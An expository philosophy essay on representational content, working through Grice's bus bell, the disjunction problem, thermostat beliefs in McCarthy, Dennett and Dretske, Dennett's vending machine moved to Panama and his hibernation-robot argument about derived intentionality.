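# Do thermostats, maps and blueprints have representational content, and do AI systems?

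## What it is to represent something, and to do so only on loan

Representational content is what a sentence, picture, signal or state of mind specifies about something, and it can be right or wrong. Weather forecasts, street maps and the belief that a shop closes at six all have it. Philosophers usually discuss it under the name "intentionality", which *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines as aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word has no special connection with intending to do something. Medieval philosophers took it from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and in the nineteenth century Franz Brentano revived it and claimed that intentionality divides the mental from the physical.

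Yet many things that seem to be about something are not minds. A thermostat has a setting and a reading, a map shows a town, and a blueprint lays out a house that nobody has built. People made all of these and decided what they were for, so whatever content they have seems to come from people. Artificial neural networks, the learning programs behind current AI systems, are harder to classify, because people build and train them but do not set their internal states by hand. Whether such systems have content of their own depends on what gives anything content, and philosophers disagree about that.

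### Vehicle, content and error

In an example from *Meaning* (Grice, 1957), a bus conductor rings the bell three times to let the driver know that the bus is full. The sound is the vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content, and the content is that the bus is full. Vehicle and content can vary independently, since a red lamp could carry the same content and three rings could mean something else on another bus line. The driver is the consumer of the signal, the one who acts on it, in this case by driving past the next stop.

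If there are empty seats upstairs, the three rings misrepresent the bus as full. Misrepresenting something is different from not representing it. The squeal of the brakes is not wrong about the number of passengers, because it has no content about them. Only what has content can be in error, so a theory of content has to allow for error, which turns out to be hard.

The three rings have descriptive content because they are correct if the bus is in the state they signal. If the conductor had rung for the driver to stop, the content would have been directive, and it would have been satisfied if the driver then stopped. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) describes both kinds of content in the same way. Each is associated with a condition, and whether that condition holds, comes to hold or fails to matters for explaining what happens next.

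### Signs that cannot be wrong

Grice contrasted the bell with another use of the word "mean", as when we say that the spots on a child's skin mean measles. Nobody can sensibly say that the spots meant measles but the child didn't have measles, whereas one can say that the bell meant the bus was full but the conductor was mistaken and it wasn't. Nor does anyone mean anything *by* the spots, as the conductor does by the bell. Grice called the spots' kind of meaning natural and the bell's nonnatural.

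Smoke is a natural sign of fire, and the rings in a tree stump are a natural sign of years of growth. Natural signs carry information about their causes but cannot misrepresent them. The link holds only against a certain background, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes. Smoke from a theatre's fog machine does not mean fire, so it is not a false report of fire, and someone who runs for the exit has misinterpreted it.

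On Grice's account of nonnatural meaning, roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. He compares showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X with drawing Mr X a picture of the same scene. The photograph would convince Mr X even if someone had left it in the room by accident, whereas the drawing would convince him only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something. Traffic lights fit the account less well, since it sounds odd to say that somebody meant something by a particular change to red, but Grice thought that even their meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions.

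This explains the bell's meaning by the conductor's intention, which is itself about the bus. Grice did not try to say where that intention gets its content.

### Original, derived and as-if content

Philosophers distinguish derived content, which a thing has only because other beings intend, interpret or use it that way, from original content, which does not depend on anyone else doing so. The conductor's thought that the bus was full has original content, because it needed no company rule to mean that. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived content with the written sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba." The marks are about Napoleon because they form a sentence in a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. Derived content is still content, so a printed timetable can be wrong about when a train leaves.

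The way a computer processes symbols does not seem enough to show that their meaning is derived from the people who read them. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes a computer as an automatic formal system, something like a chess set that plays by itself. In a formal system, the rules determine which moves are legal from the types and positions of the tokens alone. Haugeland shows that a solitaire game of jumping pegs is, move for move, the same game as one in which the player shifts dominoes between two baskets. Any meaning the tokens might have plays no part in either game. Shea describes the brain in much the same way. Those who believe in mental representations typically hold that these too interact through their physical properties, so a complete causal account of a person's movements could leave content out. If that were enough to make a computer's content derived, it would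 make a person's content derived as well.

John Searle, the best-known defender of the distinction, says "intrinsic" where others say "original". In the summary of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he grounds the derived intentionality of language in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain, which he regards as biologically more basic. "Intrinsic" is the stronger word because it implies that the content lies in the state alone. If a state in an animal's brain owed its content to the animal's evolutionary history, that content would be original, since nobody lent it to the state, but it would not be intrinsic.

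Searle also recognises a third category. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on his work, lists intrinsic, derived and "as-if" intentionality. The last covers figures of speech, and Murphy (2014), in a blog post on Searle, quotes some of his examples, such as a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature and a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture. For Searle, as-if intentionality is only a way of talking and involves no content. Murphy equates it with derived intentionality, which obscures a useful distinction. The sentence about Napoleon means something because of its users, whereas a river that "wants" to reach the sea means nothing and is not mistaken when a dam stops it. One can fairly ask whether a thermostat has derived content, like the sentence, or only as-if intentionality, like the river.

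Some philosophers reject the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett argues that the original intentionality people claim for themselves is a myth. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims in his argument, including that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between the derived and original kinds. It replies that he establishes none of the four for the contents of thoughts. The two claims named here are also hard to reconcile, since calling all human content derived already relies on the distinction.

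### Why correlation is not enough

If the content of the conductor's thought is not on loan, something else has to supply it. An obvious candidate is the kind of link that smoke has to fire. Fred Dretske started from that idea in 1981, using tools from the mathematical theory of information. In this sense, a state *r* carries information about a condition *x* when the occurrence of *r* changes the probability of *x*, so that P(*x* | *r*) differs from P(*x*). Shea's example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose raised firing rate makes it more likely that a horizontal line is in view.

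Suppose that a certain state of someone's brain occurs when she sees a cow, and that its content is whatever reliably causes it. On a dark evening, a horse across a field causes the same state. By this rule she hasn't mistaken a horse for a cow, as we would normally say. Horses in poor light are among the things that reliably cause the state, so its content is *cow or horse in poor light* rather than *cow*, and it represents the animal correctly. The same reasoning applies to any other cause of error, so the rule makes error impossible. This is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to an essay that Jerry Fodor published in 1984.

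Choosing the content that correlates most strongly with the state makes the problem worse. Suppose cows cause 90% of the state's occurrences and horses cause the other 10%. If the state means *cow*, it is right 90% of the time, but if it means *cow or horse*, it is always right, so a rule that picks the strongest correlation must select *cow or horse*. Shea adds that a state that correlates with predators may correlate even more strongly with a certain pattern of shadow on the retina, yet *predator* is still the more plausible content. Sometimes this is true even when the state indicates only a small chance of a predator.

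One proposed repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. That excludes the horse, but not the image of a cow on the retina, which is there in good light too. It also leaves open why the content is not *cow in good light*, and why the state should go on meaning *cow* after dark. Fodor's own repair was to say that horses set off the state only because cows do, and not the other way round. Shea objects that Fodor never explained this asymmetry, which leaves the suspicion that it holds because the state already means *cow*. Other repairs appeal to what the state is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no general agreement on any of these repairs, and the recurring complaint is that they assume the meaning they were supposed to explain.

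The problem also arises when no one has made an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. A theory must still exclude the question from the content of her thought.

### Three levels of representation in the sciences

Much scientific work proceeds without settling what it is to represent something, because scientists often use "representation" in a less demanding sense. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts uses of the term into three levels.

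At level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. The activity in the middle layers of a neural network represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This usage is common in machine learning. A neuroscientist who shows that some cells respond to a stimulus has evidence only of representation in this sense, though the word often implies more. Misrepresentation is impossible at level 1. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds to faces and responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like one. At level 1 the area represents *face or outlet*, so its response to the outlet is not an error, which is the same problem as in the example of the cow and the horse.

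At level 2, a representation must carry information that bears on the system's goals, in a format that a later stage could use. The retina's output contains the information needed to tell which object is in view, but in a tangled form. Later visual areas hold it in a form that a linear decoder can read by doing little more than weighting and adding up the cells' activity. Decoding studies in neuroscience work at this level, and so do many comparisons between neural networks. Error becomes possible at this level. If the face area's task is to find other people, it fails when it responds to an outlet. But the task is the researcher's hypothesis, and Baker and colleagues concede that level 2 offers no way to settle disputes about which task is right.

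At level 3 the system must use the state. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its brain cells may carry information about the direction, but activity in the area known as MT qualifies because experimenters can change the monkey's decision by intervening there. Philosophers in particular tend to reserve the word "representation" for this level. Some neuroscientists do the same, and researchers who study the inner workings of large AI models have moved towards it. An error at level 3 is a particular event with a cause. When a hand closes on empty air, for example, the misrepresentation is the state that moved the hand as though an object were there. We may still not know a state's content even when we know that the system uses it. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the strike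 at prey, but there is still a debate over whether the state there represents food or small moving objects.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their published work at a lower level than their own thinking about representation, and none placed it higher. The scheme also does not address original content. Baker and colleagues write that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels without having a mind or any real understanding. So an experiment showing that a network uses one of its states does not by itself settle whether the state's content is the network's own or borrowed from someone else.

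### What might fix content

That takes a theory of what fixes content, and there are six main candidates. Informational theories start from what a state correlates with and add a principle to exclude the wrong correlates. Theories of function, of which teleosemantics is the best known, appeal to the function of a state or of the mechanism that produces or uses it. Theories of structural correspondence appeal to a match between relations within the vehicle and relations among the things represented, like the match between distances on a map and distances on the ground. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever content an observer needs to attribute to it to make good sense of its behaviour. Some philosophers think nothing has content of its own without conscious experience, or at least a suitable tie to it. On the deflationary view, content is a gloss that a theorist puts on a mechanism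 to show how it does its job.

Shea suspects that no single answer holds for every system, and recommends studying different systems in detail to see what content must be like in each. We can compare very different cases by asking the same four questions about each, and the bell on the bus illustrates how to apply them.

1. What links the vehicle to the world? For the bell, it is a conductor who looks along the seats, together with a rule about rings.
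2. What counts as its error? Three rings while there is still room.
3. Who or what uses it? The driver, who decides whether to pull in at the next stop.
4. Would its content change if only people's intentions changed? It would. If the company and its staff agreed tonight that three rings were to mean an open door, the same sound from the same bell would mean an open door tomorrow.

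## What a thermostat represents

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a thin strip with brass on one face and steel on the other. Brass shrinks more than steel as it cools, so the strip curls towards its brass side when the room gets colder and curls back when the room warms. A screw holds one end still, while the other end moves towards or away from an electrical contact. When the moving end touches the contact, it completes a circuit and the furnace lights.

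Suppose the strip is straight at 20 °C and its tip moves 0.2 mm for every degree. At *T* °C, the tip has moved 0.2 × (20 − *T*) mm towards the brass side. If the contact is 0.4 mm away on that side, the tip reaches it when the room cools to 18 °C. The furnace runs, the room warms and the tip pulls away. Turning the dial up by one degree brings the contact 0.2 mm closer, so the furnace lights at 19 °C.

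If the strip and the contact have content, they have different kinds. The strip's bend is descriptive, and it is correct if the room is at the temperature corresponding to that bend. The contact's position is directive, and the furnace satisfies it by heating the room to the set temperature. The heating circuit is the consumer of both.

It is harder to say what counts as an error. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a room at 15 °C, the strip may bend as it would at 25 °C, so the furnace stays off. We would normally say that the thermostat misrepresents the room's temperature. But the strip itself is at 25 °C, so its bend correctly indicates its own temperature. We cannot tell from the formula for the bend which of the two temperatures the strip represents, and if anything the formula fits the strip's own temperature better.

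The same strip could be used in a warming oven, with the contact 10 mm away on the steel side. The tip would reach the contact at 70 °C and ring a bell. The metals and the formula would be the same as before, but the circuit would now close when the oven was hot and summon the cook, whereas in the house it closed when the room was cold and turned on the heat. In a drawer, the strip would still bend with the temperature, but no circuit would depend on the bend and nobody would read it, so the strip could hardly be wrong about the drawer. What a thermostat represents must therefore depend on more than the link between metal and temperature. One proposal is that it depends on how an observer can best describe the whole device.

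### Three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a thermostat has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it the belief that the room is too cold in the first case, too hot in the second and OK in the third, and the goal that the room should be OK.

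McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but conceded that the benefit was modest, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for machines whose workings we know only in part.

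McCarthy described a machine's beliefs with a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He defined *B* indirectly, by listing what makes one choice of *B* better than another. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change in reasonable ways as observations come in, and account for what the machine does, given its goals. There should also be no more of them than necessary, which is why a stone has none. A machine believes *p* in state *s* if *B*(*s*, *p*) is true for every reasonably good *B*. Complexity is not the test, and McCarthy noted that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars even though they are more complex than thermostats.

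He also considered how ascribing beliefs might help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, which kept the downstairs controller from turning off the flow, and neither thermostat was mistaken. In this case, talk of belief at least separates faults in sensing from faults in acting.

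Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints John Searle's account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy's reply listing the three beliefs. Searle admired McCarthy's courage but thought the claim absurd. In 1980 he had written that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. He did argue that if thermostats had beliefs, artificial intelligence would fail as a science of the mind, because such a science should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it cannot do so if they all have beliefs. Searle also asked what it would take for "the hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, ones that could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational.

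McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machines. He held that telephones, light switches and calculators have none. A system has beliefs only if ascribing them is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, and this is sometimes true of thermostats. A parent can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will know what to expect. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy adds the example of an electric blanket's instructions, which warn that if the control is on a radiator it will "think" the entire room is hot. He compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would invent numbers just to count single objects, but a theory of number would be worse if it left out the number one.

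Much of this dispute is about the word "belief", but something could have representational content without believing anything. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about the tank, and it seems irrelevant that the gauge is neither nervous nor dogmatic. McCarthy's own condition for legitimately ascribing beliefs is also harder to meet than he allowed. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to shut the window, put on a jumper or complain, whereas we can expect the thermostat only to close a switch.

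### One controller for a house, a tank or a train

McCarthy said that "too cold" is part of our language and that the thermostat need not understand the concept. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, draws a stronger conclusion. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so the most we can say is that it believes some *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that to make *A* more *F* it should do *K*. If we replace the temperature sensor with a float and the boiler with a pump, the same controller will keep a tank full of water. With a speedometer and a throttle, it will hold a train at a steady speed. Nothing in the controller makes one of these readings more correct than the others. Its states are about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler, much as the content of a vending machine's states, in another of Dennett's examples, depends on where the machine is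 used.

Dennett then gives the device an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. A controller that responds to shivering and buys heating oil would be no use in a water tank. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit the device's states, until in practice only one does, although in principle there could always be another.

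McCarthy compared this to breaking a cipher. A very short message may have several sensible solutions, but a long one almost never has more than one. By this comparison, an ordinary thermostat is like a very short message, so it may have several sensible interpretations.

Dennett argues that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really has an internal representation of the world around it. He places people at the far end of the same series. On this view, a person's belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in her own cellar because of where she lives and what she has dealt with, just as the thermostat's state is about the boiler it is wired to. Dennett accepts that the difference in degree is enormous, and that we learn very little about how a person works inside from understanding a thermostat.

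This gradual picture comes from Dennett's interpretationism. When we adopt what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way. Dennett sees that this threatens to count everything as a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would not move, so attributing the belief and desire adds nothing to our power to predict its behaviour.

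The thermostat is harder to exclude, because people who know little about its mechanism find it useful to say it has beliefs, though an engineer does not need to. If being a believer depended on the observer, people would not be believers to Martians who could predict all our movements from physics. Dennett denies that it depends on the observer. Martians who predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss the fact that he could have ordered the same 500 shares in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it, and although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it works is an objective matter.

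The unity condition, which Jonathan Bennett proposes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), is one test of whether the thermostat shows a pattern of that kind. Bennett allows talk of thoughts and wants only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so saying that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some adds nothing. Other animals get food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. Their situations have in common only that in each, or in others much like it, the animal can do something that will bring it food. We have to mention getting food to describe this behaviour at all, and that entitles us to mention it in describing what the animal thinks.

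An ordinary thermostat fails the test because the furnace lights for the same physical reason every time: the brass has shrunk and the tip has touched the contact. This leaves nothing for a belief to unify. McCarthy might reply that beliefs unify different kinds of thermostat. He points out that the belief structure he ascribes is more constant across possible thermostats than the mechanisms that measure the temperature. But we can unify these devices just as well, without ascribing beliefs, by describing their function, which is to turn on the heating when the temperature falls below the setting.

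Dennett's enriched thermostat does much better on Bennett's test. A shiver, a spoken complaint and the news that the thermostat is in Winnipeg have little in common physically, but each is a reason to think that the room is cold. The test depends on how complex a system's behaviour is, not on whether the system is an animal or an artefact. Systems can meet it to different degrees, as Dennett would want, but Bennett insists that some things do not meet it at all.

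### The strip's job

Neither Dennett's standard nor Bennett's explains why the candle causes an error about the room. Fred Dretske's answer, in 1988, was that the strip has the function of indicating the temperature. It acquires this function because its bend indicates the temperature and manufacturers build it into a switch for that reason. On his theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

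This is how Dretske accounts for error. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the probability of the condition, given the state, is 1, although he later considered accepting a lower probability. A state cannot indicate something in that sense and be wrong about it. But a part whose job is to indicate something may fail to do so, as a heart may fail to pump. With a candle under it, the strip no longer indicates the temperature of the room. Because its job is to indicate that temperature, it misrepresents the room. The strip could not misrepresent anything when it was in the drawer, because it had no job there.

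Dretske's theory also distinguishes two questions about the furnace. One is why it lit at ten past six, which is explained by the room cooling and the strip bending. The other is why a bent strip lights the furnace at all, rather than ringing a bell, for example. It does so because someone wired it that way on the basis of what the bend indicates. The fact that gives the strip its content thus helps explain why the device is wired as it is.

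For the thermostat, that explanation depends on people's minds. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises the three kinds of representational system that Dretske recognised. Maps and codes consist of symbols that cannot indicate anything on their own. The parts of a gauge are causally connected to what they indicate, but people still supply the function. Natural systems have indicator functions that nobody gave them. The thermostat's strip is of the same kind as a gauge, so its content is derived, although its link with temperature does not depend on anyone's intentions.

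A system can acquire a function by learning. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and then avoids butterflies with those markings. Some state of its brain already indicated the markings before the bad meal, but had no influence on what the bird ate. Now that state stops the bird from pecking, and it does so because of what it indicates. The jay's own experience gave the state its function, as the manufacturer gave the thermostat its function, but nobody had to know what the jay's brain state indicates. If Dretske is right, the state's content is original. Natural selection can also give a state such a function, over many generations.

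### Curvature or cause

Gerard O'Brien objects that Dretske misdescribes his own example. Changes in temperature cause changes in the strip, but the series of bends also matches the series of temperatures, since each additional degree corresponds to another 0.2 mm of bend. O'Brien argues that only the match explains how the strip can run a furnace. If the strip got hotter and colder but kept its shape, the temperature would still affect it, but it would be useless in a thermostat. If its shape matched the temperature without the temperature causing it to, the furnace would still come on at the right times. Manufacturers choose their metals carefully for this reason, since almost any material would warm up and cool down in the case.

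O'Brien calls this structural correspondence a second-order resemblance because the strip need not share any property with the room, whereas a wax figure shares its model's height. O'Brien's account is open to the usual objections to explaining representation by resemblance, which Nelson Goodman made famous in discussing pictures.

The most serious problem with saying the strip represents temperature is that its bends correspond to any series with the same order and spacing, such as the levels of water in a tank or the speeds of a train. O'Brien answers that the thermostat's behaviour narrows down what the bends represent. Because the thermostat switches a furnace that warms the air of the room, the bends represent the temperature of that air. The correspondence then determines which temperature each bend represents, so that a bend of 0.4 mm towards the brass side represents 18 °C. When the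 strip moves to the oven, its behaviour there makes the same bends represent the temperature of the oven's air.

Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that O'Brien has found a real alternative to Dretske's account. Dretske defined indication by probability and did not require a causal link, so the strip still indicates the temperature in O'Brien's imaginary case, where its bends match the temperature but are not caused by it. Nirshberg and Shapiro also deny that the match between bends and temperature moves the switch. If the strip were glued into one shape, the furnace would still do whatever that shape makes it do. The match explains only why the room ends up comfortable. A simple detector's correlation with its object explains success in the same way. For example, the correlation between a frog's fly-detecting cell and flies explains why the frog catches them. And if behaviour determines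 what the bends represent, O'Brien relies on use as heavily as Dretske does.

They also argue that detectors and map-like representations differ only in degree. A scale might have a spring that lengthens by 1 cm for each whole gram and does not move for less. Its length still corresponds to weight, though more coarsely than an ordinary spring's. Another spring might lengthen by 1 cm for every 2 grams, another for every 4, and so on up to one that does not move until the load reaches 100 kg. That last spring is a detector with two states, yet the correspondence did not disappear at any point in the series. A thermostat has a part from each end of the series, a strip with a different position for every temperature and a circuit that is only ever open or closed.

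Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that all structural representations are analog, and that a liquid thermometer is a typical case with a single dimension. This is another way to connect simple devices like the thermostat's strip with maps.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski try to distinguish detectors from structural representations with a scrambled thermostat. Its strip has a distinct shape for each temperature, but the shape at 33 °C is more like the shape at 17 °C than the one at 34 °C. With suitable wiring it could still control the furnace well, so its states can work as detectors without mirroring the order of temperatures. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that if the wiring responds to the shapes in the right order, the system's use of them contains that order, and an observer needs only the key to see it. But if a suitable key can find the right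 structure in any set of reliable states, structure does little to tell us which states are representations, and we have to judge mostly by how the system uses them.

### The charge of triviality

The thermostat's strip passes the strictest of the three tests that Baker and colleagues found in the sciences, because the system uses it. If someone bends the strip with a finger, the furnace will light. Some philosophers think cases like this show that such tests are too easy to pass.

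William Ramsey asks what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. He thinks a detector doesn't qualify because it merely passes on an effect. Cold air bends the thermostat's strip, which closes the circuit and lights the furnace, and this explains the device without mentioning content. A gun's firing pin also responds reliably to the trigger and fires the round, but nobody says that it represents the trigger. Tyler Burge similarly argues that we can explain simple sensors by saying what their states vary with and what they are for. Adding that the strip represents the room as being at 18 °C redescribes the sensor without explaining anything more. Burge thinks that representation begins with perception, in which a system can, for example, register the constant shape of a plate while the image on the retina changes from a circle to an ellipse.

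This seems right about how the strip itself operates. Nor do we need content to explain why the thermostat succeeds, since it is enough to say that the bend matched the temperature of the room. Content more plausibly helps explain why the strip is there, but in Dretske's account of that, it is the manufacturer who knows what the bend indicates. Ramsey, however, is more willing to count map-like structures as representations than to count detectors. If Nirshberg and Shapiro are right that detectors and map-like structures form one series, he needs to explain why representation begins at one point in it rather than another.

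A critic who thinks the thermostat's content is useless in explanation can still accept that it is derived and not merely as-if. People gave the strip a function that it can fail to perform, whereas a river said to "want" to reach the sea has no such function.

A household cannot change what its thermostat represents as easily as a bus company can change its signals. If the household agreed tonight that the thermostat was to represent the humidity of the cellar, the strip would still bend with the temperature and the furnace would still light at 18 °C. Someone would have to install a different part. The meaning of the oven alarm is easier to change. A cook may buy it to warn her that the food is drying out, and later use it to tell her that the oven is ready for the plates. The bell still rings at 70 °C, but it now means "ready" instead of "too hot". A closed circuit in the thermostat amounts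 to "too cold" because the furnace responds to it with heat, but the cook decides how to respond to the bell, so its meaning changes with her plans.

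## A vending machine moved from the United States to Panama

A cook can change what her oven bell means by changing her plans. Dennett describes a soft-drink machine's coin tester whose representational content changes just as easily, and uses it to argue that the contents of human thoughts are derived too. He calls the tester a two-bitser, after "two bits", American slang for 25 cents.

When someone puts in a quarter, the two-bitser goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q seems to mean that there is a US quarter in the slot. But the device responds only to weight, thickness, diameter and material, so it rejects some good quarters and accepts certain slugs, which are worthless discs with the right physical properties. The laws of physics link those slugs to Q as firmly as they link quarters to it, so nothing in the mechanism makes Q mean *quarter* instead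 of *quarter or slug*. This is the disjunction problem again, but it is easy to solve here. Accepting a slug counts as an error because the people who designed, built, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

Suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama and fits it to a drinks machine. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot distinguish the two coins. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the device into the same physical state as a US quarter does. In Panama, however, the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and a US quarter is a kind of slug. Accepting a US quarter used to be correct and is now an error, although nothing inside the device has changed.

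The example doesn't depend on the move to Panama. A coin dealer in Ohio might buy the same device to find quarter-balboas in boxes of foreign change. Only the user's intentions would then have changed. But the dealer could not make the device detect banknotes just by wanting it to, any more than a household could make its thermostat represent humidity that way.

### The first day at work

Suppose the two-bitser has worked in the United States for ten years, and nobody resets its counter when it moves to Panama. The first coin it receives there is a quarter-balboa. Does it identify the coin correctly, or does it mistake it for a US quarter? Opening the device would not settle this, because inside it is just like one that the Panamanian government might have ordered new.

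Dennett's answer depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the start, and its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing. Once somebody in charge notices how useful it is and puts it to work, its later states mean *quarter-balboa*.

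Dennett's claim about the accidental arrival is open to doubt. A letter delivered to the wrong country still means what its writer meant, and one could similarly say that a misdirected two-bitser is still a detector of US quarters and makes a mistake when it accepts a Panamanian coin. Dennett would probably not mind, since he thinks we have considerable freedom in how we describe such devices. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, with whom he largely agrees about the two-bitser, thinks such transitions matter little in biology. She points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that a trait passing from one function to another is usually under selection for both at once, and that any indeterminacy is temporary. Similarly, a Panamanian owner who was happy to take either coin would have a detector for both, and accepting either one would not be an error.

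Philosophers who believe in original content can accept nearly all of this. They disagree with Dennett about whether the same rules apply to people. Dennett first proposed the vending machine as a simple case of misrepresentation in a discussion with Jerry Fodor, who replied at once that it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

### Horses and schmorses

Dennett asks us to imagine a planet just like Earth, except that it has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart. Someone takes a man called Jones there, and Jones looks at a schmorse. Does he wrongly believe that he is seeing a horse, or rightly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? On Dennett's account, Fodor, Searle, Dretske and Burge all think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks the case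 is like the two-bitser's. Once we have described Jones's history, his surroundings and how he uses his state, there may be nothing more to find out.

Dennett makes the same point with a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. All the glug they have encountered was methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, they call it glug too. They are mistaken if "glug" means *methane* and correct if it means *gaseous hydrocarbon*. They know no chemistry, so nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours one meaning over the other. Dennett concludes that their belief is indeterminate between the two. Asking them would not settle it, and neither would asking Jones, since he would report the same thing whichever animal he was thinking of.

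These examples do not yet show that anyone's thoughts have derived content. Burge argues that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings, but he also holds that there is a plain fact about what she thinks. The move to Panama shows that the content of Q is not intrinsic, because it depends on more than the device. To show that people's thoughts also lack original content, Dennett needs to identify something that determines what those thoughts are about, as the owner's intentions do for Q.

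### The sleeper's robot

Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and her only chance is to hibernate in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Something must protect the capsule and supply it with energy for more than four hundred years, and she cannot rely on distant descendants to do it. A fixed installation could not move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site, so she builds a giant robot that can carry the capsule out of danger and look for fuel.

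She will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it may have to compete with their robots for energy and fresh water, or work out whether an alliance is worth the risk. It sets goals that she never considered, and some of them may take a century. Another robot may persuade it to give up its mission. It can also monitor its own states and say what it takes them to mean.

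The reasoning that applied to the two-bitser implies that the robot, too, has only derived content, because somebody made it as a tool for her own protection. Dennett then compares the robot with living things, which the biologist Richard Dawkins describes as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot act quickly or on good information, but the bodies that carry them can. People may pursue aims that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot may pursue aims that do nothing for its owner.

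1. If something else designed a system to do a job, the system has only derived content, however clever it is and however far its plans go beyond anything the designer foresaw.
2. Natural selection designed human beings to preserve their genes.
3. Natural selection counts as a designer for the purposes of premise 1, although it has no mind and no foresight.
4. Therefore human beings have only derived content.

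Dennett presents this as a consequence of believing that no artefact could have original content. Someone who found the conclusion absurd could reject premise 1 and allow that the robot has content of its own. Nanay (2006) notes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* that this is the more usual way to treat computers and people alike. Dennett instead accepts the conclusion. He holds that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic content than one on paper, because the items on both get their meaning from their role in some larger scheme of purposes.

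When we disagree about what an artefact is for, we can often ask its designer. Natural selection leaves no record of why a trait was selected, so if two accounts of the trait's function fit the facts equally well, Dennett thinks neither is true. He concludes that if content depends on function, what a thought means can be indeterminate in the same way.

### Could the robot have content of its own?

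Dretske rejects premise 1. In correspondence with Dennett, he accepted that an artefact could acquire original content, but not that it could have such content when it was first made. The robot would gain functions of its own from experience, like the jay that learned to avoid monarch butterflies.

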